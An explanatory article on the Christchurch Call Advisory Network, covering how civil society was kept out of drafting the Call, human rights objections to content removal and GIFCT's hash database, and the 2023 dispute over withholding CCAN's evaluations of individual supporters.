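# The Christchurch Call Advisory Network and civil society participation

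## What is the Christchurch Call, and how did it come to have an advisory network?

The Christchurch Call to Action (the Call) is a list of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) online. New Zealand and France launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019. Governments and companies that sign up are called supporters. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) dates from September 2019. Through it, civil society groups, academics and the internet's technical community advise on how the commitments should work in practice. New Zealand and France staffed the Call's Secretariat until a private foundation took over in 2024.

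The Christchurch Call was a response to the attacks of 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He streamed the first attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes, and about 4,000 people watched (Lakhani, 2025, *Dr Suraj Lakhani appointed to the Christchurch Call Advisory Network*) before the company removed the video, which had already spread by then. Paul Ash, the New Zealand official who coordinated the Call, told a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that Facebook took down 1.5 million copies over the weekend, and that people uploaded the video to YouTube about once a second for the first 24 hours (IGF, 2021, *OF #13 Christchurch Call & GIFCT*). He said sympathisers also made more than 800 altered versions to get past hashing, which platforms use to recognise a known file from its digital fingerprint.

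Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired the summit that adopted the Call. The first supporters were 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies. The United States initially stayed out, citing free speech, but joined in May 2021.

The text of the Christchurch Call has three groups of commitments:

- Governments undertake to counter the causes of violent extremism (through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality), to enforce the laws they already have against TVEC, to encourage ethical reporting of attacks, and to "consider appropriate action", which may include regulation.
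- Companies undertake to try to prevent the upload of TVEC and to remove it immediately and permanently. They also promise an appeals process for users, measures against the abuse of livestreaming, regular public figures on what they remove, and a review of algorithms that may steer people towards such material.
- The joint commitments form the longest group. They include research, help for smaller platforms, cooperation with police, a shared procedure for crises, and respect for human rights.

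Ash counted 24 commitments in the Call and stressed that it was neither a binding treaty nor an institution. Its text sets no penalty for supporters that ignore it and assigns no one to check whether they comply.

One of the joint commitments concerns civil society, and it shaped much of CCAN's later history. Supporters "recognise the important role of civil society" in offering expert advice on implementing the commitments, working to increase transparency, and, where necessary, helping users with complaints and appeals. The document therefore treats civil society as a helper. Civil society is not a party to the Call and had very little to do with writing it.

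### How the text was made

The drafting took about six weeks. In early April 2019 Ardern's team asked Jordan Carter, the chief executive of InternetNZ, to join an informal advisory group. InternetNZ manages New Zealand's .nz internet domain. In *Reporting back*, a post written just after the summit, Carter attributed the invitation to InternetNZ's long history of advising the country's governments and its links to civil society groups abroad. The group discussed how internet regulation tends to sweep up legitimate speech, frighten people out of speaking, and give despotic governments a tool. Its members were reassured that the Call would stick to violent extremist content. Carter also gave feedback on drafts.

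The real bargaining was between governments and the large platforms. Carter said the two sides distrusted each other, and was impressed that New Zealand's diplomats had brought them together so quickly.

Before the summit, Ellen Strickland of InternetNZ criticised the process: "This isn't a multistakeholder process. It isn't open or transparent" (Strickland (2019), in *Supporting vital voices to the Christchurch Call*). In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies and civil society all take part, though people dispute how equal their roles must be. The same post repeated an earlier warning from Carter, who could not see governments and companies finalising the text and bringing everyone else in only to discuss how to implement it, which is more or less what they then did.

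InternetNZ tried to give as many people as it could some access to the process. It set up an online forum, passed on the main concerns raised there to the drafters, and hosted a meeting between officials and New Zealand groups at its Wellington offices on 10 May. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech in the United States, organised online discussions on 8 and 10 May and planned a gathering in Paris on 13 May to agree a joint statement. The people taking part in these efforts had not seen the document they were commenting on. "We still don't know what the content of the pledge will be," the Internet Governance Project (2019) wrote in its invitation, adding that it did not know which groups would be at the official meeting. Its position had hardened by 14 May. Its *Our Statement on the Christchurch Process* (2019) complained that the leaders had refused to share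 the text and that some governments were still resisting civil society's inclusion. The statement credited InternetNZ with whatever inclusion there was.

That same day Ardern met civil society in Paris at an event called "Voices for Action". Around forty people came from research, civil liberties, civil rights and anti-terrorism organisations. Carter facilitated, and the New Zealand government paid part of the travel costs. Strickland and Farzaneh Badiei, who wrote the Internet Governance Project's statement, presented parts of a paper that EFF hosts as *Community Input on Christchurch Call* (2019). The paper brought together discussions from the preceding weeks by civil society, academics, news media and technical experts, and included a section on the process itself. According to Carter, Ardern came earlier and stayed longer than planned, and what she heard influenced how she handled later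 meetings.

On the morning of 15 May, Ardern and the King of Jordan held a round table with technology companies. Carter could watch, and Ardern repeated some of the previous day's concerns. The hosts allowed two civil society observers at the summit that afternoon, Carter for New Zealand and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council for France, but neither could speak. Carter described being in the room as a privilege, but an uncomfortable one because the observers could not raise the points from Voices for Action directly.

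Accounts differ on how much say civil society had. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended Voices for Action, wrote on the day of the launch that the leaders had developed the text "behind closed doors". In its commentary, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call* (2019), it said the Paris meeting was meant to gather ideas on implementation, "not to seek feedback on the substance". Badiei (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community*, writes that governments and companies settled the text in bilateral negotiations, consulted civil society once it was final, and permitted no changes.

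Carter's feedback on drafts probably doesn't contradict this, because Carter had access to them as an invited adviser to one of the two host governments. The other groups had no such access. They had to guess at the text, and their worries reached the drafters only in InternetNZ's summary. InternetNZ, a domain manager with a long record of advising the government, may also be unable to represent civil society at large, and Carter did not suggest that it could. The feedback may have changed some of the wording, but Carter did not name any examples. The Call refers often to human rights, and Access Now welcomed these references, but none of the three accounts traces them to InternetNZ or to anyone else outside government and industry.

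The accounts disagree about why civil society was excluded. Carter attributed the exclusion to circumstances. InternetNZ was frustrated, "even while we could see why it was so", and Ardern had acknowledged that the pace kept civil society from contributing all it could. Global Partners Digital (2019), another digital rights group, agreed that the process was rushed but also criticised it as closed. Haste is a good explanation for holding only one meeting with civil society in Paris but a poor one for withholding the text, since a draft that the companies could negotiate over could also have been sent to the forty people invited to Voices for Action.

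### The founding of the network

After the summit, InternetNZ asked participants for ideas on how to give civil society a meaningful part in what came next. Four months later, on 23 September 2019, the governments announced an advisory network at a meeting of the Call's leaders during the UN General Assembly in New York. The network was "to advise on the implementation of the Call", according to the official release, which Scoop carried as *Progress made on eliminating terrorist content online*. The release also covered a new crisis protocol, 31 more countries joining the Call, and an overhaul of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry body where companies share tools for finding extremist material.

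Badiei describes the network as an attempt to make up for the missing consultation. The network changed who could speak, but it did not reopen the Call's text. Two observers had sat silent in May, but in New York three network members addressed the leaders: Anjum Rahman of the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand, Deborah Brown of the Association for Progressive Communications, and Dia Kayyali of WITNESS (2019), which helps people use video to defend human rights.

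Groups could join the network without endorsing the Call. The Association for Progressive Communications said that it did not support every part of the Call and had joined to shape how governments and companies carried it out (APC). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, joined while still complaining of the "sidelining of civil society throughout much of this process", but also thanked New Zealand for its efforts.

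### Who belongs to it

Membership is open to not-for-profit organisations and to individuals from civil society, academia and the technical community. The founding members applied to join. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, announced in *CIS joins the Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2019) that its application had succeeded, and published the full list of founding members, which comprised 42 organisations and two individuals.

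Digital rights and press freedom groups made up a large share of CCAN's members (Access Now, Article 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Reporters Without Borders). The network also included university centres at Yale, Chicago, Berkeley and Pennsylvania, and organisations that work against extremism, such as Life After Hate, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Tech Against Terrorism. Another member, the Syrian Archive, preserves footage of atrocities and so had an interest in what platforms delete. Seven members came from New Zealand, including three Muslim organisations from the community that the gunman had attacked. CCAN has therefore had to speak both for members who mainly worry that platforms remove too much content and for those who mainly worry that they remove too little.

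Few of the founders came from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Kayyali told the leaders in New York that the work took so much time and money that it favoured "the Anglophone and European professional NGO world" over the communities most affected. Two years later Rahman, by then a co-chair, told the IGF session that the network still lacked members from outside Europe, North America and Australasia. She said the network wanted them, but joining was risky for some people.

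The network grew slowly at first. Ash put it at around 40 organisations in December 2021. By November 2023 it had more than 50 organisations and individuals, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023). In July 2024, Badiei gave a similar number for civil society organisations in the wider Call community. The network was still adding people after the Secretariat moved to the foundation. Lakhani, a criminologist at the University of Sussex, announced an appointment to it in April 2025.

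### How it runs, and what it may do

Members lead the network as co-chairs. Kayyali has been one, and in September 2022 there were three: Rahman, Badiei (who also publishes as Badii) and, on an interim basis, Katy Vaughan, a law lecturer at Swansea University. *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, an article the three wrote that month, gives the network's purpose as providing expert advice on implementing the commitments in a way consistent with human rights law and "a free, open, and secure internet". This wording is almost the same as the Call's own clause on civil society. CCAN therefore took its mandate, which is to advise on implementation, from a text its members had been unable to amend.

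The co-chairs' article does not explain how members choose their chairs or settle disagreements. They have decided at least one important matter by majority vote. In 2023 they voted not to publish CCAN's own evaluation of supporters, and the Internet Governance Project, which lost the vote, left the network over the decision. Majority rule is common in associations, but in one with such a mixed membership, the members most willing to criticise governments can be outvoted by those who prefer to stay on good terms with them.

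CCAN had no staff for its first two years. Rahman told the IGF session that she hoped to have the first employee "on board very soon", and thanked New Zealand and France for working to secure the money. The network therefore relied for its basic capacity on the help of two governments whose conduct it was supposed to advise on. The Association for Progressive Communications had told the leaders in 2019 that civil society needed resources as well as an assurance that its voice would count. Officials and company staff attend the Call's meetings as part of their jobs, while many of CCAN's members have to fit them around other work. Rahman listed resources, time and energy among the reasons that power in the Call was unevenly spread.

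In practice, members have had a good deal of access. By late 2021 they were meeting the governments of New Zealand and France every month and joining sessions with the full group of supporters. They spoke at leaders' summits in 2019, 2021 and 2022. At the 2022 summit, the co-chairs wrote, leaders treated civil society "on an equal footing with the governments and private sector". Members can also criticise supporters in public and make submissions on national laws, but so can organisations outside CCAN.

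CCAN has no decision-making power. It can't amend the commitments, require supporters to keep them or answer its advice, or impose consequences on those that fall short. Rahman said in 2021 that the Call usually relied on diplomatic persuasion, and that what to do about a country or company that persistently fell short was still being debated. The co-chairs praised the 2022 summit but also asked for civil society to have a part in decision-making, which they called "key in making the Call truly multistakeholder". In July 2024, with the foundation newly in charge, Badiei was still asking for governing rules that would give civil society a clear role and formally commit the foundation to working with CCAN.

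## What did civil society groups fear the Call would do to speech and human rights?

EFF's *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge* (2019) is the fullest early list of objections. Strickland and Badiei presented part of it at Voices for Action. It names 21 contributors, most of them from digital rights, press freedom and internet governance groups.

The contributors objected mostly to the Call's methods and did not reject the Call itself. They supported its commitments to human rights and to a free, open and secure internet, and wanted to add freedom of association, religion and assembly to the rights it mentioned. They also agreed that governments should deal with the causes of extremism offline.

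The contributors wanted the Call to exclude upload filters, software that checks a file before it appears online and blocks it if it looks like prohibited material. They argued that filters delete evidence of human rights abuses and that governments can later use them against other kinds of speech. They also objected to the phrase "online service providers", which is broad enough to include domain registrars and internet access companies. These companies generally can't remove a single video and can only cut off a whole site or user, so the contributors wanted the Call to cover only platforms that host users' posts.

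They also objected to governments handing the regulation of speech to companies. A government that bans a post needs a law, and the author can challenge the ban in court. If an official instead persuades a platform to delete the post under its own terms of service, there may be no legal decision to challenge. The Call includes a promise that users can appeal to the company, but the contributors also wanted a right to legal action.

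Access Now (2019) shared most of these concerns but still thought the Call "more measured" than the terrorist content law the EU was then drafting or Australia's new law on the criminal liability of social media executives. It thought neither law took proper account of human rights.

### Undefined terms and awkward signatories

The Call does not define "terrorist" or "violent extremist", so each supporter can apply its own meaning. Access Now gave the example of Jordan, whose king had co-hosted a meeting at the launch. Prosecutors there had used terrorism laws against journalists for reporting that criticised the government.

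WITNESS complained that some signatory governments, which it did not name, had called political opponents or human rights defenders terrorists. EFF named one government, India's, but for a different reason. It held Prime Minister Narendra Modi's rhetoric largely responsible for a rise in attacks on Muslims, and noted that rules against extremist content are very rarely applied to politicians.

The community paper raised the concern that governments would cite the Call, an international pledge, to justify repression they already had in mind, even though it gives them no new legal powers. The paper asked for independent oversight to prevent this. The only safeguard in the Call itself is an unenforceable commitment to human rights.

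Companies also have to define terrorism, and the large American ones rely on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, according to *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and WITNESS. *Caught in the Net* describes some of the mistakes that followed. In 2017 Facebook deleted a group called "Independence for Chechnya!", although the company's training manuals said that the separatist republic the group supported did not break the rules. A spokesperson admitted the error. That year Facebook also removed an Emirati journalist's satirical picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah under a rainbow flag. Moderators had instructions to remove most images of terrorist leaders.

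Critics also thought the platforms were biased in whom they pursued. Kayyali told leaders in New York that the platforms had spent years on content from the Arab and Muslim world but had begun to expel notorious white supremacists only in the previous year. APC made a similar complaint at the same meeting and said that violent misogyny and anti-LGBTIQ extremism were also neglected. This criticism was awkward for the Call because the Christchurch gunman was a white supremacist.

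### What "eliminating" content can destroy

EFF objected to the Call's aim of "eliminating" TVEC, because footage of an atrocity may be evidence of a crime.

*Caught in the Net* includes the case of a 2012 video titled "Tafas: Heavy artillery shelling of the national hospital". It showed Syrian government forces shelling staff and patients inside the hospital, and it is no longer on YouTube. Al Jaloud and colleagues do not say what triggered its removal, but they do explain how such videos usually disappear:

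1. YouTube trains software on material it has labelled extremist, such as a large set of Islamic State videos.
2. The software flags new videos that resemble the training material. Footage that victims or witnesses have filmed can look much like propaganda. Jeff Deutch of Syrian Archive told a reporter that the two are "too often indistinguishable" (in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2020)).
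3. YouTube removes the video or closes the whole channel. It has closed thousands of Syrian channels this way.
4. Someone has to appeal to get the video back. That is nearly impossible if the uploader has died, is under arrest or has lost access to email, as often happens in a war.

Investigators may not know that a removed video ever existed. The police can ask a company to preserve material, but only if they hear of it in time. Without such a request, US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days, according to *Human Rights Assessment*, a study by the consultancy BSR (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021).

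Al Jaloud and colleagues counted at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 videos of attacks on hospitals and medical facilities. They did not separate videos that YouTube removed as extremist from those lost for other reasons, so the total can't be read as a count of moderation errors.

Courts use this kind of material as evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The evidence for seven of the incidents was largely videos posted on social media and their transcripts. In a case against a former rebel who took part in executing seven Syrian soldiers, a Swedish court used Facebook and Twitter posts to establish that the soldiers were killed only 41 hours after their capture.

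Platforms could remove the videos from public view and still keep copies for investigators, and Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended changing the law to allow this. Some of the people they interviewed thought investigators already had more removed material than they could search. Keeping everything would make that worse, so someone would still have to decide which videos mattered.

### How one company's mistake can spread

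Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. Its best-known tool, launched in December 2016, is a shared database of hashes. When a member company decides that a video is terrorist content, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members compare new uploads with the stored hashes, and each decides what to do about a match.

If one company had wrongly classified the Tafas video and shared its hash, every other member's system could have recognised the same file. A company that deleted matches automatically would have repeated the mistake without anyone there watching the video. The database holds only hashes, which are strings of numbers and letters, so an outsider inspecting it could not tell that one represented footage of a shelled hospital. EFF complained in 2019 that outsiders did not know what companies were adding, how many entries were wrong or how many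 users appealed.

Platforms had long used hashes to detect images of child abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them, but the legality of terrorist material depends more on context. A civil society letter to the European Parliament, published by ARTICLE 19, pointed out that a video used to promote violence in one place may be essential to news reporting or research in another.

Critics worried most about small companies, which they expected to delete matches automatically because they lacked the staff to review them. Allison-Hope and colleagues heard that many small companies instead reviewed content by hand because they lacked the technology for automated moderation. But they also found that small companies relied on the database far more than large ones, which used it as one of many sources of tips. Since a few large companies supplied most of the hashes, their judgements about terrorism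 influenced moderation well beyond their own sites. By the end of 2024 the database had 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025).

### The 2020 letters and GIFCT's answer

In early 2020 GIFCT invited applications for a new Independent Advisory Committee that would include governments. A group of human rights organisations declined to apply and explained why in a letter of 25 February to the four founding companies. The copy that Human Rights Watch published has 18 signatories.

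They had three main complaints:

- **Extra-legal censorship.** The signatories expected governments to use their place in GIFCT to push companies into stricter rules. Platforms would then remove lawful speech worldwide, with no law or court order behind the decision.
- **Secrecy.** GIFCT had published its first transparency report in 2019, but outsiders still could not check whether the database was catching journalism or evidence of war crimes.
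- **The place given to civil society.** Governments had helped negotiate GIFCT's future while civil society was "a barely consulted afterthought". Some groups also took money from governments that might sit on the committee, or feared reprisals from them.

The signatories asked for an independent human rights assessment, an outside audit of the content behind the hashes, and much more public information. GIFCT's interim director replied privately on 3 April, but the signatories did not think this addressed their concerns. In July they wrote again, this time to Nicholas Rasmussen, a former US counterterrorism official who had just become GIFCT's first permanent director. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the second letter repeated the warnings about censorship and secrecy and asked for a meeting. It also acknowledged a drawback of the boycott, which had left the committee made up almost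 entirely of officials and academics.

According to the list published by the Centre for Internet and Society, eight of the groups that signed both letters were founding members of CCAN: Access Now, ARTICLE 19, the Association for Progressive Communications, the Committee to Protect Journalists, the Dangerous Speech Project, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Syrian Archive and WITNESS. They had therefore joined CCAN and refused GIFCT's advisory committee within a few months. One likely reason is that GIFCT's committee would have included government officials, whereas CCAN has no government members.

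GIFCT commissioned BSR's assessment in December 2020 and published it in July 2021, which met the first of the February demands. Allison-Hope and colleagues confirmed much of the critics' case. They found that the field's disproportionate focus on Islamist content harmed human rights, and that the hash database could lead to overbroad removal. One of their 47 recommendations was to define TVEC by behaviour rather than by membership of a listed group, which would cover far-right attackers better and cast less suspicion on whole communities.

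Rasmussen (2021), in *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen*, answered that GIFCT did not let governments add hashes directly and that companies using the database had to offer users an adequate appeal. This did not fully answer the censorship objection, because the signatories were worried about governments influencing companies, which can happen without access to the database. He also promised a human rights policy and talks on preserving evidence within a year. The longer-term commitments included an outside review of the hashes and a requirement that people check content before a company adds its hash.

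GIFCT has since brought in START, an American terrorism research consortium, to help improve the database. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, that work examined the criteria for including material and produced recommendations for GIFCT to carry out during 2025. Reviewing the criteria is useful, but it can't show how many existing hashes break them, which was the purpose of the audit.

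BSR, which had advised GIFCT, later wrote that GIFCT's openness after the criticism had helped it win trust. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* also credited GIFCT with new safeguards, but warned that small platforms have less capacity to review matches and that removed evidence may be impossible to recover.

### The appeal to European governments

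On 2 November 2020, members of CCAN asked EU governments and the European Commission to uphold the commitments they had made in the Call, according to Access Now's published summary. The EU was then close to agreeing a law on terrorist content. Many of these governments were supporters of the Call, so the network was using a voluntary pledge as a standard for binding legislation.

The draft law let authorities in one EU country order content hosted in another to be removed within an hour. Critics thought such a short deadline would push companies towards using filters. A week after CCAN's appeal, 16 organisations sent the negotiators a separate letter, published by Statewatch (2020), asking for further amendments to protect free expression and personal data.

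The final law, Regulation 2021/784, came into force in June 2021. It addresses several of the objections:

| Objection | What the regulation says |
|---|---|
| The definition could cover journalism and research | It exempts material published for journalism, education, art, research or countering terrorism |
| Companies would have to use filters | Authorities cannot require automated tools |
| Removal destroys evidence | Companies must keep removed content for six months, for appeals and terrorism investigations |
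| One hour is too short | The deadline stays, counted from receipt of the order |

In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2021), groups urged the European Parliament to reject the final text. They argued that its ban on requiring filters is weaker than it looks, because a company with an hour to act may install one anyway. The rule on keeping content also does little to help people investigating, for example, the shelling of a hospital, because it does not mention war crimes.

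### Those who wanted more removed

Other non-profits wanted the same law to pass. The Counter Extremism Project's *Regulation Is Needed To Protect Citizens From Terrorist Content Online* (2020) called it a crucial measure against propaganda that helps terrorists recruit and train. The organization was not a founding member of CCAN, but civil society groups were also divided over the Call. The Internet Governance Project recalled that groups wanting greater suppression of hate speech had supported the Call, while many others feared for free expression and accurate journalism.

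People whom extremists target have reasons both to want extremist content removed and to fear how it is removed. Copies of the Christchurch video can hurt Muslim survivors and encourage imitators. But Muslims and Arabic speakers are among those most likely to lose legitimate posts to a badly designed filter. Kayyali argued that safety and free expression were both rights and that the Call had to balance them. In practice, that meant taking white supremacists more seriously while making fewer mistakes when moderating everyone else.

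The two camps also disagree about whether removing content works. The community paper cited a 2017 literature review from King's College London, which found that only a minority of published research supported restricting online content for security purposes. But the review covered work on radicalisation from 2006 to 2016, before the Christchurch livestream. Even if removing a video does little to prevent radicalisation, it can spare the victims' families from coming across it.

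### Transparency from governments

The community paper called for governments as well as companies to publish regular figures on every official demand, local or national, that restricts speech or access to information. Company figures alone are incomplete because each company sees only the requests it receives. When an official reports a post informally, the company may also count it as an ordinary breach of its own rules.

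The EU regulation now requires national authorities to report each year on the removal orders they issue, but not on informal requests. After the Call's 2022 summit, Rahman was still asking governments for more transparency reporting "that is consistent and comparable", in a statement from Inclusive Aotearoa Collective Tāhono (2022), the New Zealand community organisation she co-leads.

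## What happened when the network tried to check whether governments and companies kept their promises?

No one was assigned to check on supporters, so the first stocktake of the Call relied on what they reported about themselves. New Zealand and France ran this stocktake, the Christchurch Call community consultation, about a year and a half after the launch. They wanted to learn what measures supporters had taken, how effective supporters thought the Call was, and which areas needed more work.

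The consultation's results came out shortly before the leaders' summit of May 2021. ICT4Peace, a CCAN member, singled out two achievements: new protocols for dealing with TVEC and the reform of GIFCT. Ardern and Macron listed similar achievements at the summit, according to the *Case Study* by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). InternetNZ's *Christchurch Call Summit charts next steps* noted that the consultation also found areas needing further work. Anyone could confirm that GIFCT had relaunched, but that was a joint achievement and did not show whether any one government or company, such as India or Twitter, had kept its own commitments.

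Self-reports are weak evidence of compliance because supporters choose what to include, so a government can describe its best programme at length and leave out a commitment it has ignored. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023* is a later example. It mentions a declaration on information integrity that Canada launched with the Netherlands, a digital citizenship programme that had supported 110 projects since 2020, and money for Tech Against Terrorism, which helps small platforms find and remove terrorist material. Some of this clearly fits the Call, which asks governments to support media literacy and all supporters to help smaller platforms. But the department does not go through the commitments one by one, admit to any shortfall, or say which programmes Canada would have run without the Call.

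### The pilot evaluation

CCAN began its own pilot study in May 2022. The fullest official description comes from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which housed the government's Christchurch Call unit. The department was replying to a freedom of information request under the Official Information Act, and Crump (2024) quoted parts of the reply for the broadcaster Newstalk ZB in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*. According to the department, CCAN designed and carried out the pilot on its own initiative and "using its own resources". The network had few resources, and five months earlier it had still been hoping to hire its first employee.

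The pilot covered ten supporters:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter.

CCAN called these ten supporters "a selective sample". By May 2024 the Call had 56 governments and 19 companies, according to *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, so the ten can't represent all the others. But they included some of the largest and richest supporters, which should have found it easier than most to document their work.

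The choice also put CCAN in an awkward position, since two of the governments it was assessing, New Zealand and France, ran the Secretariat.

The network sent surveys to the supporters and did desk research. This was an improvement on the consultation, because CCAN could compare a supporter's claims with what it could find elsewhere. But a survey depends on the supporter's willingness to answer, and desk research will usually miss confidential work, such as cooperation with the police during an attack.

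The pilot looked at only some of the Call's commitments. According to its *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023), the Christchurch Call Advisory Network wanted to know how the commitments had shaped supporters' policies on terrorist and violent extremist content, and whether those policies respected human rights and a free, open and secure internet. It also examined how supporters worked with civil society and the Call's other members.

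The co-chairs gave some first results in September 2022, four months into the project. Badii and colleagues wrote that supporters needed to connect their policies and regulations more closely to the Call. They also wanted clearer evidence of human rights due diligence, which means working out in advance whom a policy might harm and how to prevent it. For a government drafting a law on removing extremist videos, that would include asking how the law might affect journalists and people documenting war crimes. The co-chairs also wanted clearer and more meaningful engagement with civil society.

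CCAN's main finding, when it eventually published, was that it had struggled to find evidence that supporters had implemented their commitments "beyond declarations of intent to do so". When supporters had done something in response to the Call, they rarely said so, which made the Call's effect difficult to measure. CCAN said this raised questions about how consistent the effect was across governments and companies.

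CCAN was asking both whether a supporter had done what it promised and whether it had done so because of the Call. The second question is much harder to answer, so CCAN's findings don't show that supporters did nothing. France, for example, has to apply the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which covers much of what the Call asks of governments, but the EU was already drafting that law when Macron and Ardern launched the Call. The same problem arises with companies, and Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, gave the example of a tool to help small platforms protect their users. The Call promoted the tool, but Google built it, and Howell thought it would very likely have appeared without the Call.

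CCAN's finding could therefore apply both to a supporter that had done a great deal under other laws and to one that had done almost nothing. It would take an assessment of each supporter to distinguish between them.

The report's executive summary is more positive about the Call, describing it as an "influential global convening body" that can "drive impact across stakeholder groups". CCAN may well have been right that the Call was good at bringing people together, but its claim about impact is hard to reconcile with its difficulty in measuring any.

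### The dispute over publication

CCAN had also written reports on the supporters it assessed, and it sent them the reports before publication. In the statement announcing its withdrawal from CCAN, the Internet Governance Project said this led to "significant pushback" from people in governments and companies who were more senior than those who had dealt with the evaluation. The people who had cooperated with CCAN apparently would not have to defend the results themselves.

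The Secretariat received some of the objections directly and was copied into others. It then told CCAN that publishing the reports could undermine trust within the Call's community. According to the Internet Governance Project, which did not say who delivered the warning, the network also heard that some countries would refuse to engage with it in future and that dealings with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". Exchanging letters with a minister's office would have been a poor substitute for the regular, informal contact with working officials that made up much of CCAN's access.

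The members voted by majority not to publish the individual reports. The Internet Governance Project announced on 6 November 2023 that it would leave the network on 9 November, after three years as a member.

Its account and the New Zealand government's differ mostly in emphasis:

| | Internet Governance Project | New Zealand government |
|---|---|---|
| State of the reports | "Finished" when CCAN sent them out | "Draft" |
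| What the Secretariat did | Strongly discouraged publication | Expressed concern about trust |
| What the majority chose | To "bury" the reports | To publish "a fuller summary" of findings and recommendations |

Both accounts can be true. Neither indicates that the individual reports were ever published, and voting to publish only a summary means withholding the rest. "Bury" is a fair word for what happened to the assessments of each supporter, but less fair for the evaluation as a whole, since CCAN put the most damaging general finding on its website. The 20-page document is probably the "fuller summary" that the department had in mind.

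It matters whether the reports were drafts or finished. People usually share drafts to get corrections, so an official who objects to one may just be giving the feedback requested, while objecting to a finished report is closer to trying to stop it.

The department's reply dates the sharing of the drafts to November 2023, but the withdrawal statement of 6 November treats the sharing, the objections and the vote as past. For both to be right, senior officials in several countries would have had to read the reports and object, and CCAN would have had to consult them and hold a vote, all in under a week. More likely, the drafts went out earlier and the department got the month wrong, or it was referring to a later version.

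The department refused to release the content of the objections, which would be more informative than the dates. It told Crump that the correspondence was confidential and that releasing it could harm New Zealand's international relations. As a result, the public doesn't know which supporters objected or whether they had found real mistakes. A government would have had a reasonable complaint if CCAN had overlooked one of its laws, but not if it simply disliked an unfavourable assessment.

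### What Mueller said about India

The affair attracted little notice until April 2024, when Newstalk ZB interviewed Milton Mueller, the founder of the Internet Governance Project, who had worked on the evaluation. Mueller thought India was failing to keep its promises. He said its government did not appear to have "much of an official commitment" to the Call, "so we simply wrote that up" (Newstalk ZB, *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'*, 2024).

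Mueller's remark about India is the most specific public comment on any individual assessment, and it resembles the general finding. Mueller was describing an absence of official commitment, which is not quite the same as evidence that India had broken a particular promise. The remark also comes from one reviewer on one side of the dispute. India may have had an answer, and may or may not have been among the governments that objected.

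Other critics went further than the evidence. In *Full of Sound and Fury*, a comment piece for New Zealand's Free Speech Union, Hanne wrote that the Call had suppressed a report by "an independent auditor". The supposed auditor, the Internet Governance Project, was a member of CCAN working on CCAN's own evaluation, and fellow members outvoted it. Hanne also reported that Mueller had spoken of being "indirectly threatened", which fits the warnings in the withdrawal statement.

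### Was the majority right?

The account of the vote comes from the losing side, so the majority's reasons have to be inferred from what CCAN's leaders said about the Call at other times and from the network's situation.

CCAN had no formal power and could influence governments and companies only by talking to their officials and staff, who were free to stop talking to it. The network also had no guaranteed role in the Call (Badiei was still asking for one in 2024), so a government offended by its assessment could have cut it off without breaking any rule. The governments most likely to do so were presumably those with the worst assessments, whose policies CCAN had most reason to try to change.

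CCAN's leaders also thought the access was worth having. In April 2023, while the evaluation was under way, the network praised Ardern for building "a useful forum for stakeholders to work together on complex issues". The co-chairs wanted a larger part in the response to attacks, when companies and governments decide within hours which videos and manifestos to take down. They couldn't contribute much to those decisions unless they knew the people involved and had their trust.

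Several current and former members discussed the alternative at a workshop in Swansea in June 2024. According to Inclusive Aotearoa Collective Tāhono's *Terrorism and Social Media Conference 2024* (2024), participants described an inherent imbalance of power, since governments can pass laws and companies have far more money. They found it alarming for governments and companies to make major decisions without civil society as a check. Their argument also applies to the vote, though they were not discussing it. If CCAN had lost its place, governments and companies would have kept meeting without it.

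There is also a practical argument for publishing only the summary. The evaluation was a pilot, and if CCAN had published the reports over the supporters' objections, they might have refused to fill in the next survey, leaving CCAN with only desk research. The summary at least put the general finding on the record while keeping a second evaluation possible.

Losing access would probably also have hurt some members more than others. The Internet Governance Project is based at an American university and works on several other international bodies, so it could leave the Call and still have plenty to do. A small group representing people whom extremists target may have had few other ways to reach Meta or the French government.

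The Internet Governance Project, however, argued that access had little value for a network that could not use it to criticise. It said that nobody enforced the commitments, so states had no real incentive to improve, and that some governments did not want critical independent advice. It complained that too many CCAN members held back criticism "to maintain privileged access to governmental policy makers". In its view, only an appearance of accountability remained. Its statement still expressed respect for the efforts of France and New Zealand, and for most of the civil society groups that stayed.

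The strength of this argument depends on how a voluntary pledge works. Embarrassment is about the only penalty the Call has, and it only works on a supporter that someone has named. A finding about ten supporters together lets each assume that it describes the other nine, and it is unfair to any that did well. A report on their own government would also have been more useful to a journalist in Delhi or Ottawa than a general remark about declarations of intent.

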